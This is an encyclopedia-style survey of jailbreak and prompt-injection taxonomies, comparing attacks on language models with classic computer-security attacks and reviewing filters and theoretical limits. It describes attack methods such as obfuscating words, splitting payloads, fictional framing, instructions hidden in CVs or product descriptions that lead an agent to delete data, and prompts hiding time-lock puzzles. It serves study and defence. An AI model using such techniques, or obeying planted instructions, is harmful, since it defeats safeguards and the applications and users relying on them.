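# Jailbreak taxonomies for language models and the computer-security ideas behind them

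## Language models, their safeguards, and the security terms used here

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a language model produce output that its safety training or filters are supposed to prevent. In 2023 researchers began to describe jailbreaks with terms from computer security, such as obfuscation (disguising the form of a text while keeping its meaning), payload splitting (sending forbidden content in harmless-looking parts) and virtualisation (having the model act inside an invented scenario). Classification schemes, or taxonomies, have multiplied since. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label sets for jailbreaks and a related attack, prompt injection. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of security paper that organises and compares existing work.) They found little agreement even on what to sort by. Some schemes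 sort attacks by how much of the model the attacker can see, others by how the text reaches the model, and others by what went wrong in training.

### One sequence of tokens

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, which produces a "base" model. A base model can continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer a question. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it further, on text laid out as conversations, which makes it follow instructions.

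A chat model receives a conversation as a single formatted sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, explains the formatting. A chat begins as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions to the model, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. In one example, the system message tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Software converts the list into one sequence, with control tokens marking where each role begins, and adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then explains, in pirate dialect, that helicopters are not food. Without the final marker, it might have continued the user's message. The markers are a convention and can differ even between models with the same base. Two chat models that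 developers fine-tuned from Mistral-7B use different markers, and each performs drastically worse with the wrong set.

Documents, web pages and the outputs of software tools go into the same sequence. Damianakis and Psounis note that any run of tokens in the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) can in principle influence what it does next. Developers train models to give the system message more weight than a web page, and several vendors publish rankings of whose instructions should take priority. But models learn to follow these rankings with varying success, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

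### Safety training, input filters and output filters

Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the protection is built into the model and adds very little to the cost of running it. The drawback is that developers have to repeat the work for every model, according to *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another systematizing paper.

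Filters sit outside the model. An input filter screens the request before the model answers, using hand-written rules or a classifier (a smaller model that labels text as allowed or forbidden). An output filter screens the answer before the user sees it, and may block or rewrite it. Xu and colleagues list two other kinds of defence: safety instructions in the system message and intervention while the model is generating text.

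Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* that adding its first filters to a safety-trained model cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also required 23.7% more computing power and made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper on the successor system, the first system was vulnerable because one classifier examined only prompts and another only responses. Some attackers broke a harmful question into innocent-looking fragments, which the model then put back together. Others got the model to answer in disguised terms, so that the answer looked harmless without the question.

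Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that examines question and answer together. It more than halved the number of successful attempts by human testers but required 50% more computing. To reduce the extra computing, the company added a lightweight first check, which looks at the model's internal signals and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the new system and no "universal" jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works across many queries. Anthropic still says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

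### Where the word "jailbreak" comes from

In 1979 the Unix operating system gained a command, chroot, that changes which directory a program treats as the top of the file system. A program started this way cannot name any file outside that directory, and administrators came to call this enclosure a jail. FreeBSD, a system descended from Unix, introduced a "jail" command in 2000. The computing term "jailbreak" probably first meant escaping one of these enclosures.

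iPhone owners gave it the modern meaning. They removed limits that Apple had built into the phone, mostly to install software that Apple had not approved, and owners of game consoles did much the same. In security terms this is privilege escalation: someone gains rights on a system that its maker or administrator did not grant.

Jailbreaking a language model is loosely like jailbreaking a phone, in that users get round limits the vendor built in. But a phone jailbreak exploits a flaw in code and changes the device, and the vendor can often fix the flaw with an update. A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and it may consist only of ordinary sentences.

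MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques whose entry *LLM Jailbreak* uses the term in a sense closer to phone jailbreaking. MITRE also counts changes to a model's parameters or safety mechanisms as jailbreaks, and it lists privilege escalation as one use of a jailbreak, when an attacker wants the model to operate tools for them. Xu and colleagues use the narrower sense, in which the attacker writes prompts and cannot retrain the model.

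### Jailbreak and prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The confusion is understandable, because "jailbreak" refers to what is attacked, the model's own safety training, while "prompt injection" refers to how an attack works. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user, because the model does not reliably separate instructions from data.

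Suppose a developer has trained a model never to swear. A user prompts it directly, with no system message, for a scene about a foul-mouthed parrot, and the model writes one in which the parrot swears. This is a very mild jailbreak. It cannot be an injection, because nobody had given the model any other instruction to override.

David C's example of injection comes from recruitment. An employer has a model score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it. If the model obeys, the candidate has overridden the employer's instruction. Safety training may not prevent this, even if it makes the model's refusals flawless, because developers don't train models to refuse to recommend someone for an interview.

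If the hidden line makes the no-swearing model fill its assessment with curses, the attack is both an injection and a jailbreak, because it overrides the employer's instructions and gets past the model's training. Real test data include such cases. The TaskTracker dataset has harmful requests inside material that the model was only supposed to process, and Damianakis and Psounis count these as injections whatever their goal. They exclude benchmarks that only list toxic requests, since those contain no instruction to override. In their account, vendors' rankings of authority put safety training and the developer's hard rules at the top, with jailbreaks attacking that top level and injections breaking the order below it.

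The name "injection" comes from SQL injection, in which a database executes an attacker's data as a command. David C thinks the parallel is misleading and prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

### A formal definition, and why the judge sees the original request

Xu and colleagues put the narrower sense of "jailbreak" into symbols. Take a safety-trained model M and a harmful request P that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T, which turns P into a new prompt T(P). T might translate the request into another language, or set it inside a story. The model's response is R = M(T(P)). A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then compares the response with the original request, and the attack is a success if

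Judge(R, P) = true,

which means that R does what P asked for.

Xu and colleagues deliberately leave T(P) out of what the judge sees, because the transformation may change the wording so much that the result is no longer useful for matching intent. If T puts the request into a cipher, a judge who sees only the cipher may not be able to tell what the attacker wanted. If T turns the request into a prompt for a story, a harmless story is a good answer to T(P), and a judge comparing the two would wrongly record a success. A few pages later, however, Xu and colleagues contradict this in the text around their formula for success rates, where they give the judge the transformed prompt. This looks like a slip, but a tester who followed that version could get different numbers.

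The definition also requires that the model would refuse P in its plain form. A tester who doesn't check this will count answers the model would have given anyway as successes for T. A judge who only checks that the model didn't refuse may also pass answers that are wrong or useless. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks damage the model's abilities, lowering its score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%.

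### Access and attack success rate

An attacker with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, but can still adjust the prompt after a refusal and try again, or rehearse on a different model. An attacker with white-box access also sees the parameters and internal signals, and can compute which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. Only six of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues tabulate need white-box access. Defenders need only black-box access to put a filter around a model, but they need white-box access for safety training and checks on internal signals.

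The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the judge rules that the model gave the harmful output. With N attempts, and S equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N.

Suppose a tester transforms 50 requests that a model refuses, sends each one once, and an automated judge counts 12 successes. The ASR is 12/50, or 24%. A human expert then rereads the answers and accepts only nine of the 12, which lowers the ASR to 18%. Xu and colleagues use this gap, six percentage points here, to measure how much to distrust an automated judge.

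The counting rule can affect the ASR far more than the choice of judge. Suppose each try has an independent 24% chance of working. If a tester gets ten tries at each request and counts it as broken when any of them works, the ASR would be 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%, for the same attack on the same model. Real tries are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats ASRs as estimates for this reason, and gives two conditions that together make comparing them meaningful. Roughly, the rates have to estimate comparable quantities, and each has to be a valid measure of its own quantity.

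### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy sorts attacks along an axis, which is a single property such as technique, cause, goal or access. It may be single-label, giving each attack one class, or multi-label, giving each attack every class that applies.

The most basic use of a taxonomy is to provide shared names, and in June 2026 the lack of them had consequences. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. The company believed the reason was a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, whose account Willison (2026) quotes, Fable had refused to review flawed code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned the output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that test the fixes. Anthropic called this "a potential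 narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Moussouris denied that it was a bypass of any kind, because defenders need the model to find and fix bugs. The formal definition of a jailbreak does not settle this disagreement. "Fix this" can count as a transformation of "review this", but someone still has to decide whether the first request was harmful and whether the repaired code fulfils it.

Testers also need a taxonomy to know what they have covered. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens, which is far too many to try. Testers can instead try some attacks of every known kind, provided that the kinds correspond to real differences in how attacks work. Labels are currently too inconsistent to check this coverage across tests. None of the more than 20 public prompt-injection datasets that Damianakis and Psounis surveyed uses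 a standard set of categories.

Two attacks with similar ASRs may also need different defences because, as Xu and colleagues point out, they may exploit quite different weaknesses. For example, a filter that decodes text before checking it will help against requests in cipher, but not against a request in plain English that a fictional setting has made to look legitimate.

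## Three program attacks applied to ChatGPT in 2023

On 3 January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, six computer scientists told OpenAI that old ways of attacking software could also get past ChatGPT's safeguards. Their February paper, *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li et al., 2023), described three classes of attack, namely obfuscation, virtualisation, and a combination of code injection and payload splitting. OpenAI soon blocked many of the prompts, but the names of the attacks stayed in use.

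### Language models as programs

The borrowed names depend on the claim that a model that follows instructions behaves like a computer program. Kang and colleagues list four abilities that ChatGPT shares with a programming language: joining strings, assigning a string to a variable, carrying out steps in order, and branching, which means choosing the next step according to a condition. They demonstrated the first three with a harmless request for a Twitter thread about inflation, which they supplied in pieces. ChatGPT put the pieces together and wrote the thread. For branching, they made the choice between two requests depend on whether a phrase contained the word "eggs".

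They compare these abilities with return-oriented programming, a technique for attacking ordinary software. Many operating systems make each region of memory either writable or executable, never both, so an attacker who writes new code into memory as data can't run it. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues showed how to attack a program without adding code. A program's executable memory already contains many short instruction sequences that end in a "return", which sends the processor to an address stored on the stack (a working area of memory). An attacker who controls the stack can fill it with the addresses of chosen sequences, so that each return starts the next one. The building blocks of such an attack are called "gadgets", and Roemer's group found enough of them in the standard C library to perform any computation.

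Kang and colleagues compare a model's ability to join strings and follow steps to the gadgets used in return-oriented programming. The comparison holds in one respect, because in both cases keeping out forbidden material doesn't help much if the attacker can build the same behaviour from permitted parts. It is otherwise loose, because return-oriented programming only works after the attacker has diverted the program from its normal course, usually through a memory error. A chatbot's user hasn't diverted anything, since the model is meant to follow users' instructions. A software maker can also fix the memory error and leave the program's functions intact, but removing a model's ability to combine pieces of text would make the model worse.

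### Obfuscation

Traditional antivirus scanners look for signatures, which are byte patterns typical of known malware. Obfuscation defeats them by changing a program's bytes without changing what it does. *Malware Obfuscation Techniques* (You and Yim, 2010) describes how malware and scanners changed in response to each other. Malware authors first encrypted the body of the program with a new key for each infection, but the small routine that decrypted it stayed constant, so scanners matched that instead. Malware authors then varied the routine too. Scanners began running suspicious files in an emulator, where the malware decrypted itself and exposed its unchanged body. Later malware rewrote its whole body with each generation, for instance by reordering its subroutines. One virus had ten subroutines, which allow 10! = 3,628,800 orders.

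In the language-model version, a filter replaces the scanner. Kang and colleagues replaced words likely to trigger OpenAI's filters with misspellings and synonyms. ChatGPT still interpreted the requests correctly, and its answers could use the correct spellings, which surprised the researchers.

A processor runs an obfuscated program exactly as it would the original, but a model has to infer the intended word from a misspelling, and a synonym may change the request slightly. OpenAI's filters also relied on a trained classifier rather than a list of signatures. Such a classifier can learn to recognise misspellings, and Kang and colleagues point to existing research on defending against typos.

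The analogy leaves out safety training. A processor runs a program whether or not it is harmful, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests. Disguising a word may explain why a filter passed the prompt, but not why the model answered even though it had interpreted the word correctly. Alexander Wei and colleagues tried to explain this kind of failure later in 2023.

### Code injection and payload splitting

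Attackers can use payload splitting to evade a network intrusion detection system, which searches traffic for the signatures of known attacks. Data cross the internet in packets, and an attacker can divide a signature between two of them. A system that checks each packet separately finds no match, but the target computer joins the packets and receives the whole attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed how to evade detection this way in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, and Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012) still listed packet splitting among five common methods in *Evasion Techniques*. The classic defence is to reassemble the packets before looking for signatures. In *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi regard the memory and processing this requires as an obstacle at speeds above ten gigabits per second.

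In code injection, by contrast, the attacker puts instructions where a program expects data and gets the program to execute them, as in SQL injection. Kang and colleagues treat the two as one class, which they call "indirection" in their results. In their version, the prompt splits the request into fragments, none of which needs to look harmful by itself, and the model joins them before answering.

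However, all the fragments arrive in the same prompt, so the input filter receives the whole payload at once and doesn't need to track earlier messages. It does need to determine what text the fragments will form when the model joins them, which makes the attack more like obfuscation than packet splitting. Reassembly, the classic defence against packet splitting, is also harder to apply to prompts. A detection system can reassemble packets by a fixed rule because they carry numbers that give their order, but a prompt can describe how to join its fragments in any words the model understands.

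"Code injection" fits even less well. A chatbot's user is entitled to give it instructions, so the fragments don't cross any boundary between data and commands. The attack is a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection because the fragments don't override an application's instructions.

### Virtualisation

The classical example is an attack on iPhones. In 2021 the research group Citizen Lab captured an exploit from the spyware company NSO Group that someone was using against a Saudi activist. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, analyzed it. The victim didn't have to tap on anything, because iMessage processed the attacker's file before showing the message. The file had a GIF's name but was a PDF containing an image in an old compression format. A bug made the decoder for that format reserve too little memory, which let the attackers use drawing commands to read and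 write memory outside the image.

The attackers still had to calculate where in memory to write. The image format had no scripting language for this, but it had drawing commands that combine pixels using logical operations such as AND and XOR. The attackers used more than 70,000 of these commands to build a small emulated computer that could add and compare numbers, and they ran the next stage of the attack on it. Apple fixed the bug in September 2021.

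Kang and colleagues compare this emulated computer to a fictional scenario. Their attack sets up a story over several prompts, which they liken to starting a virtual machine, and then makes the harmful request as part of the story.

The iPhone exploit is a poor match for a jailbreak by fiction. A bug broke the phone's protection, and the emulated computer then supplied arithmetic rather than hiding anything from a scanner. A jailbreak by fiction has no such bug to start from, and the model can write a persuasive email without a story. You and Yim describe something closer, in which malware writers compile a program for an invented processor and include an emulator to run it. Analysts have to understand the processor before they can read the program, and by then the writers may have switched to another one. But You and Yim discuss this as obfuscation, whereas a fictional scenario can state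 the request in plain words, in a setting that makes it seem acceptable.

A virtual machine also normally confines the program inside it, and Kang and colleagues note that an attack has to reach the underlying system to cause harm. Fiction doesn't confine the text inside it, so if a character in a novel writes a scam email, the user can copy the email and send it.

### The experiment

Kang and colleagues tested the attacks on 25 scenarios, five in each of five categories: hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing (which they define as scams that extract personal information), scams that take money directly, and fake grassroots promotion of products. They first made each request plainly and then with each attack. A prompt counted as a bypass if it triggered none of OpenAI's three safeguards, namely the input filter, the output filter, and the training that made the model give useless answers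 to malicious requests. They report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Category | No attack | Obfuscation | Code injection and payload splitting | Virtualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Phishing | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Scams | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
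| Product promotion | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All scenarios | 13 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

More than half of the scenarios got through with no attack. Kang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may not have considered scams and product promotion malicious. Because there was no refusal to bypass, those 13 scenarios can't be used to show that an attack works, and they fall outside the formal definition of a jailbreak.

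The overall success rates were 100% for obfuscation, 100% for virtualisation and 92% for the combined class. The table shows the combined class succeeding in 24 of 25 scenarios, or 96%, but for the overall rate Kang and colleagues counted only the 12 scenarios that hadn't passed in plain form, which were ten on hate speech and conspiracy theories and two on phishing. The combined class succeeded in 11 of those 12, or 91.7%. The one failure must have been among the two blocked phishing scenarios, or the rate would have been 100%. The other two classes each succeeded in all 12, so the gap between 92% and 100% is a single scenario.

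The attacks succeeded in all 12 scenarios, but with so small a sample the true success rate could be as low as about 74% (95% confidence interval), even if the scenarios were independent random draws. In fact the researchers chose the scenarios themselves and reused templates within categories. They also report writing every prompt in fewer than ten attempts, so they could presumably revise a prompt until it worked. The experiment shows that people without special expertise could quickly find a way past these safeguards, but its results can't be used to rank the three classes.

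It doesn't isolate the three attacks very well either. The payload-splitting template also includes a fictional premise about the model, which would fit equally well under virtualisation, and its success might be due as much to the fiction as to the splitting. Elsewhere Kang and colleagues combine classes on purpose, as in one example where obfuscation and splitting each failed alone but a prompt that used both got past the filters.

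A separate test measured the quality of the output. The researchers generated 50 emails for five scams with each of five models, and human raters scored them from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's opening emails averaged 4.42 for convincingness, against 2.26 for text-ada-001, a much weaker OpenAI model. Kang and colleagues conclude that models write convincing text "despite our attacks". But they didn't compare attacked prompts with plain ones, so they couldn't measure whether the attacks reduced quality. Three of the five scams also came from the category that OpenAI's safeguards had let through every time without an attack.

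OpenAI replied on 9 January that it knew of the issues, and then changed its systems so that many of the specific prompts stopped working. Modified versions still worked when the paper appeared. These figures come from tests against the safeguards of early 2023, which predate the classifiers that companies such as Anthropic now use, so they can't be used to estimate success rates against current models.

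### The price of a scam email

Kang and colleagues also asked whether such attacks would make financial sense for a criminal. They first estimated the cost of human labour from call-centre wages, the lowest of which was $1.24 an hour in 2007, or about $1.80 after inflation. At that rate, a typical call of three minutes and 20 seconds costs $0.10. A second estimate, based on the pay of people who write short summaries, was $0.15 to $0.45 per email.

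OpenAI had not yet published a price for developer access to ChatGPT, so the researchers used the price of a related model, text-davinci-003, which was $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. That gave $0.0064 per email, which implies an average length of 320 tokens. Their higher estimate of $0.016 relied on an outside guess that ChatGPT cost $0.0003 per token to run. The two estimates are inconsistent, because at $0.0003 per token a 320-token email would cost $0.096, nearly as much as the lowest estimate for a human-written email.

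The researchers' blog post gives a much lower figure for ChatGPT, $0.00064 per email, because the price changed after the paper appeared. On 1 March 2023, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT's model to developers at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (OpenAI, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*), a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003 (Willison, 2023). The researchers updated their post to match.

In February 2023, Kang, Li and colleagues wrote only that the cost of generating text with a model was "likely lower" than that of human effort, and their figures implied that it was 6 to 70 times lower. In the 2024 version for an IEEE security workshop, they estimated that the model was 125 to 500 times cheaper. The tenfold price cut could account for most of the change. The 2023 estimates for the model cover only the cost of generating text once an attack works, not the time someone spends finding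 the attack. They also have little to do with jailbreaking, because all five scam scenarios got past the safeguards without an attack.

### Undecidability and the limits of filters

Kang and colleagues argue more generally that, because models are like programs, an input filter has a limited ability to stop attacks unless it first runs the model. They reason that the only way to predict the behaviour of a sufficiently complex program is to run it.

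The argument goes back to the halting problem, which shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. For the same reason, no checker can always tell whether a program will produce harmful output, such as a certain forbidden text. If one could, someone could take any program Q, suppress its output, and add a last step that prints the text. The new program would print the text only if Q stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

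Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give a formal version. They represent a program as a Turing machine M, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and its behaviour as L(M), the set of inputs it accepts. If ℙ is the set of behaviours that the provider permits, a filter has to decide whether the program's description, ⟨M⟩, belongs to the set

{⟨M⟩ : L(M) ∈ ℙ}.

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can do this for every M unless ℙ contains either all the behaviours that a Turing machine can have or none of them.

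Real models don't meet the theorem's conditions because their prompts, answers and memory are finite, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result "does not technically apply" to them. A model with a limit on the length of its answers always stops, so a provider can filter its output by running it, reading the answer, and then deciding whether to release it. All that remains of the argument about inputs is that a filter saves no computing if it has to run the whole model first.

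In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove the point about computing requirements as a theorem for finite systems. They use time-lock puzzles, messages that a sender can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time can recover the instruction, but if the cryptography is secure, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

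Ball and colleagues prove that some models have no efficient input filter, but not that ChatGPT is one of them. They accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. They answer that artificial-looking weaknesses have turned into real ones before, as in 2016, when an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Their argument is a good reason not to promise perfect filters, but it includes no estimate of how often a particular filter will fail. An imperfect filter can still be useful, as Anthropic's first classifiers were.

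The 2023 experiment's attacks produced readable emails and posts, and OpenAI's output filter could examine the finished text. When the filter let through hate speech in plain English, it made an ordinary classification error. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call attacks like these "just special cases" of fundamental limits on filtering, but the experiment's results can be explained without those limits.

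Output filters face a theoretical problem when the answer isn't readable. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a model can apply any reversible transformation g that the user specifies, such as a cipher, and that a disguised forbidden text is still forbidden if the user can decode it. For any harmless sentence that a filter would allow, some g turns a forbidden text of bounded length into that sentence, and the filter can't detect whether the user has the key. To be safe, it would have to block the harmless sentence and, by the same reasoning, every other sentence. The only consistent policies are therefore to allow everything or to allow nothing. Unlike the argument from Rice's theorem, this one holds for finite outputs.

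The strict result from Glukhov and colleagues assumes that the filter examines only the output. In practice, the user usually has to tell the model which transformation to use, and a filter that reads the question with the answer can look for that instruction. They acknowledge that the result doesn't cover such filters, or methods that examine a model's internal signals. Anthropic's newer system uses both. Ball and colleagues prove a different result for output filters that read the prompt and may use more computing than the model. Their result assumes a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. That assumption may fit a business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee better than it fits hate speech.

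Splitting a task between conversations is harder to prevent. Glukhov and colleagues describe a "mosaic prompt", in which a user requests the components of a malicious program in separate chats, where each looks harmless, and then assembles them. This resembles packet splitting more closely than the 2023 attack does, because no single check covers all the components. It also demands more of the attacker, who must already know which components to request and how they fit together.

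Both groups borrow remedies from computer security that don't depend on recognising harmful text. Kang and colleagues mention sandboxing and protected memory, which limit what a program can do whether or not anyone has identified it as malicious. Glukhov and colleagues propose access controls that prevent text from untrusted sources from affecting sensitive tools or data. These measures can stop a model from sending an email on an attacker's behalf. They help less against a jailbreak meant only to obtain the email's text, because the attacker succeeds as soon as the model displays it.

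## Prompt injection compared with SQL injection

Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, developers could pay to use an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3, in their own software. They usually put a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate into French, before the user's text in each prompt. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which the user's text contained its own instruction. GPT-3 followed that instruction instead of translating it, even when the developer's part of the prompt included a long warning about such tricks.

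The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" because he saw an obvious parallel with SQL injection. The company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it had already reported the vulnerability privately to OpenAI on 3 May. Willison (2025) credits the name to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had drawn the same parallel on 13 May by asking whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "the equivalent of sql injection".

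### How parameterised queries stop SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. OWASP, a security organisation that also ranks prompt injection first among attacks on language-model applications, explains the older problem with a query that looks up a customer's balance. Suppose an application builds the query by inserting whatever the customer types between two quotation marks. If the customer types Smith, the database receives

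`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'Smith'`

The database's parser, which works out the structure of a query, finds a command and a quoted piece of text, and the database looks up Smith. But if the customer's name is O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early. The parser takes O as the name and tries to read the rest as SQL, which produces an error. An attacker would follow the apostrophe with valid SQL, and the database would execute it with the application's permissions.

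In a parameterised query, the developer writes a placeholder where the name belongs:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The developer defines all the SQL first, and the name is sent separately as a value. The database never parses the name as part of the command, so it simply compares O'Brien with the names in the table. It would handle an attacker's input the same way, as a name to search for, even if nobody recognised the attack. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* strongly discourages "escaping" input instead, which means marking its special characters as ordinary text, because the method varies between databases and can't guarantee protection in every case.

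Placeholders can't stand for the name of a table or column, so OWASP recommends that the application choose those names from a fixed list. Developers also have to use placeholders in every query. Malwarebytes dates the first documented SQL injection exploit to 1998. David C puts the peak of the attacks around 2010 and describes them as rare in websites now. That may be too optimistic, since SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before.

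### Why prompts have no equivalent

Willison hoped for a "parameterised prompt", with one field for the developer's instruction and others for data. OpenAI already had a GPT-3 model with separate fields for instruction and input, but it still followed instructions planted in the input. Separate fields in the interface don't help if the model processes their contents in the same way. By April 2023 Willison thought that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with existing kinds of language model.

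Chat models' role markers look a little like SQL's quotation marks, but no parser enforces them. A SQL parser treats a properly quoted customer name as data, even if it is written like a command. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that language models identify who is speaking by writing style rather than by the role markers.

David C argues against the analogy in a piece the National Cyber Security Centre published on 8 December 2025, because SQL separates instructions from data and language models don't. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A language model only predicts the next token, so developers who train it to favour some instructions, or who mark which text is data, are trying to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have. David C concludes that there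 may never be a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. The worry is that people with web security experience will assume one exists and may then build models into important systems before anyone has dealt with the risk, as happened with SQL databases.

Tests of existing defences give some support to this pessimism. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who knew how the defences worked succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper also cites attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, working as a coding agent. They were 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. A defence with these rates prevents many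 incidents, but an attacker who keeps trying has a good chance of getting through. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, had already objected that even a 99% effective defence would only delay an attacker, who would eventually find the remaining 1%.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that a model can't provide a guarantee by itself. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a word has the same embedding in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email. Suppose a classifier has to tell from the model's internal signals whether text came from a trusted source, and half of the samples did. Its lowest possible error rate is

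P = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of signals, to 1, when the two distributions don't overlap at all. At TV = 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.

Pant and colleagues show that the distributions overlap for the initial embeddings, but they only assume it for the later signals, which also reflect context. The property they prove impossible to guarantee is also stricter than resistance to injection. It requires that rewording or re-encoding an input without changing its meaning never alter the model's decisions, even slightly. A model could violate this through a tiny change in its probability of refusing, yet never follow an injected instruction. The theorem is therefore poor evidence about how often injections will succeed. It also doesn't apply when software outside the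 model decides which actions to allow.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers the comparison with the confused deputy, which comes from a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* and calls it nearly true. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

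The user supplied a file name where the compiler expected one, and the compiler did what its programmers had written. Nobody had injected any code, so separating commands from data would not have protected the billing file. According to Hardy, the failure happened because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using.

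Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two kinds of authority, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand it another for the debugging output. Users couldn't hand over a capability for the billing file because they wouldn't have one.

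The comparison is easiest to follow when the language model has tools. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of an agent, meaning a model that can take actions through software, with access to a shop's database. When a user asks it to summarise the products, the agent reads an instruction that an attacker has planted in one product's description, follows it, and deletes a table. Parameterised queries wouldn't prevent this, because the agent itself issues the deletion command, and the database receives a valid command from an authorised program. Giving the agent a read-only database account would prevent it. OWASP recommends such restrictions as a second layer of defence against SQL injection, but here they have to be the main defence.

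David C calls models "inherently confusable" because, in this account, their confusion has no remedy, unlike the compiler's. That is plausible for the model alone, but software around it can still track whose authority an action depends on, as capabilities did for the compiler.

### Separating data from control outside the model

The SQL analogy still holds for the underlying flaw of sending data and commands through the same channel. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces this flaw to the 1960s, when people made free calls from AT&T pay phones by playing a certain tone into them. The tone worked because the network carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but neither would remove the flaw. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the telephone industry later moved the signals to a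 separate channel.

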